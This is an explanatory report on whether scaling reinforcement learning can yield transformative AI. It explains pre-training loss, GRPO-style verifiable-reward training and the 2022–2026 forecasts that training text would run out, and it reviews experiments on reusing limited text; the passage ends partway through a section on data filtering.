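# Whether scaling reinforcement learning can lead to transformative AI, and what the dispute over running out of training text shows

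## The question and the training methods behind it

Developers build most of today's large language models in two main steps. A model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of human writing. In the second step, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded attempts more likely. Since late 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from RL. Some researchers expect that scaling up both steps will produce AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Others think someone will first have to invent another way for machines to learn.

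AI forecasts depend on whether existing methods are enough to produce transformative AI. If they are, the timing depends mostly on quantities that people can count and project, such as chips, electricity, money and the supply of tasks for models to practise on. If they are not, it depends on a discovery, whose date can't be projected from trends. There is a precedent in the worry, in 2022 and 2023, that developers would run out of human text to train on and hit a "data wall". Enough has happened since then to check whether that worry was right.

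### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

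In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers took the phrase to mean something smaller than intended, the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars, and AI that reshaped a few industries would not come close to matching it.

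AI companies more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that describes a system's capabilities rather than its effects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps AGI as the company's mission without defining it. Google DeepMind's new institute requires AGI to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg also uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

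Because thresholds for AGI differ so much, people can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Legg called such declarations premature. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Brockman more or less agreed, describing AGI as "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

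AGI and transformative AI don't always coincide. A system might transform the world through science alone but fail at things any adult can do, and so fall short of DeepMind's definition of AGI. A system can also meet a loose definition of AGI while changing very little. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Transformative AI is the better measure for the question about scaling because it specifies how large the effect must be without specifying what kind of system causes it. Its drawback is that the effect may appear well after the system exists.

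### Pre-training, loss and compute

Training begins with pre-training. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

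Researchers track progress by the loss, the average error on text that they kept out of training. For a single token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Over T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

A model's loss on a token is 0 if it gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave it one tenth. A model with an average loss of 2.30 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, but no model will reach zero on human writing, because nobody can predict every word a stranger will choose.

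Reducing the loss takes compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Larger models and more training text both require more compute. The compute-optimal scaling law, a rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text, made the supply of text look like a pressing problem. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small chess-playing models on up to 52 billion tokens, using between 6.5 × 10^16 and 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Commercial language models use many thousands of times more compute.

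Pre-training produces a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but nothing in its training favours a correct continuation over a typical one. Given a mathematics question, it may produce a solution, a common mistake or another question.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

RL trains the model to earn a reward rather than to match a text. When the rewards are verifiable, a program assigns them by comparing the model's final answer with a known one or by running its code against a test suite. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presented a family of openly released models, introduced the name "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" (RLVR) for a final training stage of this kind. A year later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). For longer jobs, developers build an RL environment,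 a simulated task with its own tools and automatic check, in which the model can practise repeatedly.

One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model first writes multiple attempts at the same problem, anywhere from a few to hundreds according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025). The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. The checker then scores each attempt, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average to calculate the attempt's advantage, which determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely, and how strongly.

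Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. In the form of GRPO that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out, the advantage is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
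- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the two correct attempts slightly more probable and those in the six wrong attempts slightly less probable. Clipping, a limit on each update, discourages large changes in any token's probability. Training then continues on other problems.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. If only 1 attempt in 8 had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some implementations skip the division. In the worked example, the two advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25.

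Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so when a solution succeeds, training makes its unnecessary steps more likely along with the useful ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to repair software, where an attempt took about ten rounds of commands and the final reward did not show which rounds had helped.

### Why RL on language starts from a base model

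If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations, since it wastes problems that are far too easy or far too hard. Practically every language problem is far too hard for a model without pre-training.

The chess models of Shen and colleagues illustrate how rarely random output would earn a reward. They write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so a model that picked tokens at random would produce a particular move about once in 43 million tries, and a puzzle may require several correct moves in a row. Language models choose from far larger vocabularies, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. In board games, a model can start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned from self-play alone, without human games.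 Even random play produces winners and losers, so there is a reward to learn from at the start, whereas random text almost never solves an equation.

Some pre-training is not always enough for RL to work, either. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. None earned any reward, although two ran about five times longer than the others. All four learned the task in a setting where the base model already succeeded about 20% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found a middle case on one math competition problem. After RL, a model that had already learned the correct derivation reproduced it about 85% of the time, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

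In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) worked out how many successes RL needs to teach a skill to very small models trained from scratch on puzzle games. In these games a familiar tool sometimes stops working, and the right move after a couple of failures is to switch to another. Whether RL taught the switch depended on how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch, which the researchers could calculate before training. The chance of learning it was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

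When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the pre-training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made it even rarer. With four to eight times the budget, however, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. So a weak start increased the budget needed but did not make learning impossible, at least in models of at most 85 million parameters. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of being learned.

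### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute is used to change a model's parameters, while inference compute is used each time someone runs the finished model and leaves the parameters unchanged. RL makes the two easy to confuse because much of the work in RL training consists of generating attempts, which is the same operation as answering a user. Patel and AJ call RL "inference heavy" for this reason. The compute used to generate these attempts still counts as training compute because the developer uses it once and the improvement stays in the model.

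RL also tends to increase inference compute, because models learn to write out longer reasoning before they answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, observed this lengthening during training. They then raised their model's score on a mathematics competition from 77.9% to 86.7% without further training, by sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. A new model's better score may therefore come partly from better parameters and partly from more compute per answer. The difference matters a lot for forecasts of economic effects, because users pay for inference again with every task.

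### Four meanings of "sufficient"

People who call RL sufficient for transformative AI can mean quite different things by it.

The strongest form of the claim is that RL needs no pre-training. AlphaZero is the best evidence for this, but for reasoning in language, Shen and colleagues consider an approach based on experience alone "not yet practical", for the reasons above.

A more plausible view is that today's base models are good enough and that more RL on top of them will produce transformative AI, even if pre-training stops improving. Patel and AJ came close to this view in June 2025, when they wrote that RL "could be the last paradigm needed before AGI" and noted that laboratories were still spending little on RL compared with pre-training. Whether they were right depends on whether RL can produce abilities that the base model lacks, and on how fast the cost of RL rises.

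Others expect scaling pre-training and RL together to succeed, helped by the ordinary improvements that engineers make every year. Brockman appears to agree. In an April 2026 interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". The chess experiments give some reason to consider the two stages together, because models with a lower loss after pre-training did better after the same amount of RL.

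The word "ordinary" makes this claim ambiguous. RLVR was a new training stage not long ago, and it could count as either a further method or a routine improvement. Memory is similarly hard to classify. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis counts continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience in use, among the things AGI still requires. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a model stores memories in its parameters or in notes it writes is a detail. The two could therefore disagree about whether the same system had required a new method.

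The most modest claim is that current training methods only have to produce systems good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and expects AI systems to do a significant portion of its research by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. If that works, a sceptic could be right that continual learning needs a new method but still overestimate how long it will take to find.

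These four claims run from hardest to easiest to satisfy, so evidence against a stronger claim may not count against the weaker ones. For example, an experiment in which RL fails to make up for a weak base model is evidence against relying on RL alone. It has much less bearing on what RL could do with a better base model, and hardly any on automated research. The evidence on data, costs and abilities therefore has to be assessed separately for each claim.

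## Forecasts that training text would run out

The worry about running out of training text grew out of a 2022 finding about how best to use compute. Until then, developers had mostly used additional compute to train larger models on about the same amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that a smaller model trained on far more text would perform better with the same compute. The finding made good models cheaper to run, but it also meant that future models would need much more text than developers had planned for.

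### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text.

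If D stops growing, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, no matter how many parameters the model has. In that sense the formula contains a data wall, although the loss would approach that limit gradually.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute C is about 6 × N × D. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The best balance minimizes the sum of the second and third terms, which makes D grow in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, so text and model size should each grow roughly with the square root of compute. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponent for text at only 0.27. A thousandfold increase in compute would require about 6 times as much text by the older estimate and 32 times as much by the newer one.

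The team tested the law by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). It did better on nearly every evaluation, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

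Later research supports growing text and model size at the same rate more strongly than it supports the exact numbers. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit, upheld equal growth but not the published constants, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the figure of 20 as an empirical calibration. A limitation that mattered more for the forecasts was that no model in the original study got through its whole dataset even once, so the experiments did not show what a model gains from training on the same text again.

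### How much text a training run needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, and the compute formula becomes:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D², so D = √(C/0.3)

A run of 10^27 FLOP then needs √(3.33 × 10^27) tokens, or about 58 trillion, for a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. A later estimate put all the usable public text at 300 trillion tokens, and a run that needs that much takes 0.3 × (3 × 10^14)² = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Because the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, using about five times as much text takes 27 times as much compute.

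Many developers deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Such an "overtrained" model is slightly worse than the best one they could have built with the same compute, but it is smaller and so costs less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, a training run needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as it would at 20 with the same compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 100 per parameter |
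|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| 5 × 10^25 | 13 trillion | 29 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10^28 | 300 trillion | 671 trillion |

### The forecasts of 2022

The first prominent warning was a 2022 forum post, "chinchilla's wild implications", by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. It compared the amount of text the new law required with the amount that seemed to be available. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) reports that the post found only enough high-quality text for a compute-optimal model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would have about 112 billion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 2.2 trillion tokens. The post used the published constants, which Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a summary of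 the replication, describes as a poor fit. Its general point depended only on training text growing in proportion to model size, a finding that has held up.

One forum member, commenting on *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022), argued instead that Chinchilla should mainly reduce confidence in how general and useful such scaling laws are.

In November 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI turned the warning into dated forecasts. They projected the size of the largest training datasets and the total stock of text, then estimated the year in which the datasets would become as large as the stock.

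Two projections of dataset size started from the largest dataset then in use, about 2 trillion words. One continued the historical trend, in which datasets doubled about every 16 months. The other took a forecast of compute and used the Chinchilla law to calculate how much text that compute would require.

Estimating the stock was harder. For text of any quality, they combined five rough models based on figures such as the number of internet users and the size of web archives. The estimates ranged from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, and they trusted the upper end least, because reaching it would mean recording people's phone calls and private messages. The stock was growing by only about 7% a year, far more slowly than the datasets, so if those trends continued, the datasets would eventually use all of it.

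Developers preferred high-quality text, which Villalobos and colleagues defined as text that had passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes. They counted digital books, scientific papers and public code, and found a few trillion words. In existing datasets, these sources made up 30 to 50% of the total, and most of the rest came from the web. Assuming this mix would stay the same, they estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. This assumption was the weakest step, because nobody had counted the good text on the web and the estimate therefore depended on the mix developers were using in 2022.

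The projections were that high-quality text would run out in early or mid-2024, and almost certainly before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050, and images until sometime between 2030 and 2060.

The paper attributed about half of the recent improvement in language models to larger datasets and warned that AI might slow down without them. But Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues did not think this likely. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), their summary of the paper, they called their own assumptions "unrealistic" because they left out synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and any big advance in learning more from less data. After polling Epoch's staff, they estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

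People who repeated the dates rarely included that figure. Palazzolo's *Are We Running Out of Training Data?* cited a forecast from Stanford's AI Index that high-quality text would probably run out that same year, and called the timeline worrying.

### The sceptic and the believer

By the end of 2023, people were arguing less about when human text would run out than about whether anything could replace it. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023; not the Patel of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*) presented the argument as a fictional dialogue between a sceptic and a believer.

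The sceptic started from an admittedly loose estimate that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP to train. Under the Chinchilla law, that training would need 100,000 times more text than existed. Better algorithms, images and repeated text might each give a one-time gain, but the need for text would keep growing with compute. The remaining option was for models to generate their own text or practice tasks, and the sceptic thought nobody had shown that this worked at scale.

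By the formula, a compute-optimal run of 10^35 FLOP needs about 580,000 trillion tokens, so to get this shortfall the sceptic must have assumed a stock of about 6 trillion. The later estimate of 300 trillion shrinks the gap to about 2,000-fold, and no plausible recount of the web could close the rest. If the 10^35 FLOP figure was anywhere near right, the believer's case had to depend on something other than the supply of text.

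The believer replies that the text shortage is an odd reason for pessimism. If a simple method would produce a human-level mind given a larger internet, then intelligence is surprisingly easy to build, and some substitute for the missing text will probably work too. The believer expects that substitute to come from RL, arguing that once a model can solve a hard problem 1% of the time, training can reward those successes and raise the rate to 10%, then 90%. This argument, which comes close to describing RLVR, was written about a year before RL began to account for much of the progress in language models.

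The sceptic answered that RL had so far only brought out abilities that models already had. If RL had this limit, running out of text would stop scaling; otherwise, it would matter much less. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

People at the laboratories tended to side with the believer, though they gave few reasons in public. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that data would probably not be "a blocker" but declined to give details. Elsewhere, Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%.

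### The 2024 revision

In June 2024, Epoch published a new estimate that moved its central date from 2024 to 2028. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

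This time they estimated the web directly. Villalobos and colleagues took the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and multiplied it by the average amount of text on a page, about 7,000 bytes. At about 4 bytes per token, and after allowing for uncertainty in each figure, this came to 510 trillion tokens. They then made two adjustments:

- Quality: experiments with filtered web text suggested that developers could use 10 to 40% of it, once they had removed duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse.
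- Repetition: a model can usefully read the same text more than once. Published experiments implied that repetition could be worth 3 to 15 times as much text, and the authors capped the benefit at 5 times, because the higher values would take an impractical number of passes.

For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and a threefold gain from repetition brings that to about 300 trillion. The 300 trillion is an "effective" stock that already includes rereading. It contains only between 50 trillion and 200 trillion tokens of distinct text, so a developer would have to start repeating text well before using up the whole stock.

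Both adjustments came from later findings about the usefulness of existing text, not from new human writing. The first forecast, in 2022, was based on the assumption that web text was useful mainly as a companion to books and papers. In 2023 researchers found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Other experiments that year showed that models could read a dataset several times with little loss, which added a factor of two to five.

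The estimate of demand changed less. Datasets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest now held 10 trillion tokens or more, including the 15 trillion used for Meta's Llama 3. The forecast combined this trend with a projection based on compute, giving the two equal weight. Demand reached the available stock of text in 2028, at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. This is above the 2.7 × 10^28 in the worked calculation because the stock would by then have grown to about 400 trillion tokens. If developers overtrained their models fivefold, they would use up the stock a year earlier, and with hundredfold overtraining they would use it up by 2025.

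As in 2022, the researchers did not expect progress to stop. They calculated that developers with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep enlarging their models and gain as much as they would from up to 100 times more compute with unlimited text, after which the improvement would level off. They thought that synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning would probably overcome the shortage. Using all private messages and social media would raise serious legal and privacy problems and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because the need for text grows so quickly.

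In its headline, the Associated Press reported that text could run out "as early as 2026", the earliest year in the new forecast's range. But O'Brien (2024) also gave the turn of the decade in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*.

Some existing text is also off limits to developers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the best and most popular web sources in three large datasets, according to a Nature feature of December 2024. The share of these sources' tokens that websites had closed to data-gathering software rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20 and 33% in 2024. Epoch's estimate does not account for such restrictions, so the stock that a law-abiding developer can use may be smaller. But even a large error in the stock would change the date only modestly. Epoch's Pablo Villalobos told Nature that ten times as much text would delay it by only about three years.

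### Sutskever and "peak data"

The best-known statement of the worry came from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and had done much to make scaling popular. According to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, a forum post from the time, he had already told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He went further in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where he said that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He reasoned that compute keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet". In a longer quotation in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he compared training data to a fossil fuel and said that it had already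 run out.

Sutskever still expected AI to advance. In the same talk, he predicted superintelligent machines and offered several ways forward, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* lists as agents, synthetic data and more inference compute. He predicted that one training stage would stop being dominant and that something else would take over.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* recounts Elon Musk's claim that AI developers had exhausted all human data. Taken literally, this was false, because most private text had never been available to them. At the end of 2024, Villalobos had the impression that nobody at the large companies was panicking.

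### How the forecasts look in 2026

Training runs exceeded the forum post's limit in less than two years. Llama 3 used several times the 2.2 trillion tokens that a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla would need.

Epoch's first forecast predicted demand well but greatly underestimated supply. It put the supply of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens at Epoch's rate of 0.8 words per token. The largest known datasets passed that size in 2024, almost exactly when projected. The text did not run out then, because developers had learned to find good text in places the estimate had left out. The 2022 paper had acknowledged that it might be wrong if someone found a way to extract high-quality text from low-quality sources.

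The forecasts for lower-quality text and images are harder to score because their dates are still in the future. The text forecast also depends on a distinction between low-quality and high-quality text, which has become less clear now that filtered web text counts as good training material.

It is also too early to judge the 2024 revision, because the period it covers has only just begun. Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if all that compute had gone into pre-training, a compute-optimal model would have needed 41 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of the estimated stock. The compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP about two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, which is early 2028 and close to Epoch's central date. This is a loose check,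 because the leading companies no longer publish the size of their datasets and larger runs than Grok 4's may well exist.

Sutskever's statement is the hardest to judge, because whether it was right depends on what he meant by "as we know it". Pre-training stopped being the main source of new progress when RL took off, but every language model trained with RL still starts from it. His remark that the data had already run out doesn't fit Epoch's numbers, unless he meant only the text that was easiest to collect.

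### Whether a shortage of text would slow progress

Each forecast combined an estimate of how much text was available with an inference about what would happen once developers had used it up. Events so far have mostly tested the estimate.

Language models kept improving in 2025 and 2026, and much of the improvement came from RL, which doesn't need a new trillion tokens of human writing at every step. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that progress in AI depends on ever more text. It also supports Patel's believer on the narrower point that RL could be made to work once base models were good enough. But it doesn't refute the inference. The improvement happened while there was still text left, so it can't show how well pre-training would do without more text, or how far RL could go on base models that had stopped getting better.

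The apparent slowdown in pre-training around 2024 is weak evidence that text was running out, because it could have had other causes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in the growth of pre-training runs to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had. A company that short of chips would hold back even if it had plenty of text. The disappointing reception of OpenAI's very large model GPT-4.5 could also have had causes other than a shortage of text.

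The inference will remain untested until a developer trains a leading model with so much compute that the ideal amount of training text exceeds the usable stock. A commenter on the forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thought that models trained on 2024 levels of compute should still have more than enough text. The commenter expected runs with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best models then in use to arrive around 2029 to 2031. The experiments on repeated and synthetic text suggest what might happen when usable text runs short, but they used far smaller models.

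The shortage could also come sooner or be worse than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies. That rule comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for each token and may do best with much more text for each parameter in use. A commenter on *On AI Scaling* estimated that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about what the largest systems of 2028 might supply, would do best with 2,500 trillion tokens. That is about eight times Epoch's effective stock. To reach it, the commenter suggested repeating 80 trillion tokens 30 times, far more than the one to four passes that Epoch described as typical in 2024.

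## Experiments on learning more from limited text

A model trained on the same text 30 times learns less from the later passes than from the early ones. Researchers can measure how much less by deliberately training small models on too little text. They have used the same approach to test other ways of dealing with a limited supply of text, such as changing the training method, loosening the filters on web text and using models to generate more text.

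### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) carried out more than 400 training runs for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the standard reference on repeating training text. In one experiment, they kept model size and compute the same and varied only how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

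They then adjusted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of training tokens with a smaller "effective" number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With four passes, R is 3 and D′ is 3.7 × U, so the repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times the distinct text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Thirty passes over 80 trillion tokens would be worth about 1,100 trillion new tokens, less than half of the 2,400 trillion processed in training.

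Even this is probably too optimistic. In the formula, the benefit of repetition levels off, but in practice too many passes make a model overfit, which means that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula greatly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing each run on repeated text directly with models of the same size trained on new text. The main experiments used models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

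The best number of passes also depended on model size. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same text, the best number fell from about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text along with model size, the best number hardly changed. A developer who had used all the text on the web would be training larger and larger models on the same text, so each new model would gain less from rereading it.

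Mixtures of experts are even more sensitive to repeated text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with dense models that used the same number of parameters per token. At the smallest size, dense models could be trained on the same text eight times with little harm, while mixtures of experts got noticeably worse at four passes and had lost all their advantage by 32. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those not in use for a given token. This weakens the case for the suggested 30 passes, which were meant for a very sparse model.

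Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped a lot. With enough dropout, mixtures of experts beat dense models even after 64 passes over the same text. Nothing that Jha and colleagues tried worked as well as new text, however. Their largest model had 8.5 billion parameters in total, whereas leading openly released models have hundreds of billions.

Light repetition has also worked well in other tests. For example, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters did about as well when trained twice on 200 billion tokens as when trained once on 400 billion.

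### Spending more compute on the same text

Developers may also be able to make up for missing text with extra compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as was helpful. With the usual training settings, extra passes over the text and larger models both eventually raised the loss. Much stronger weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero, prevented this. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that strong weight decay cut the penalty for overfitting by about 70%.

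The largest gain came from ensembles. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens and combined their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, they estimated a maximum gain of 5.17 times.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so the researchers replaced it with a single model. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained the single model on a mixture of this and the original text. The single model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage.

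Training still takes a great deal of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has 10 million parameters. The ensemble of five models had 700 times as many parameters in total, and each model read the text several times, so training it took thousands of times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass. Compute-optimal training on 3.75 times as much new text would take only about 14 times as much compute as that pass. No leading developer has thousands of times more compute than it needs to train compute-optimally on its text, so none can use the full method for frontier models for now.

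Ensembling could be useful sooner in specialised subjects, where text is already scarce. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained with standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens.

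Some changes that take less compute also help, but by a smaller amount. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input during training and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

### Better text or more text

Filtering improves the average quality of training text but leaves less of it. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web dataset, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens selected from a collection of 240 trillion. Whether filtering this heavily helps depends on how much compute a developer has.

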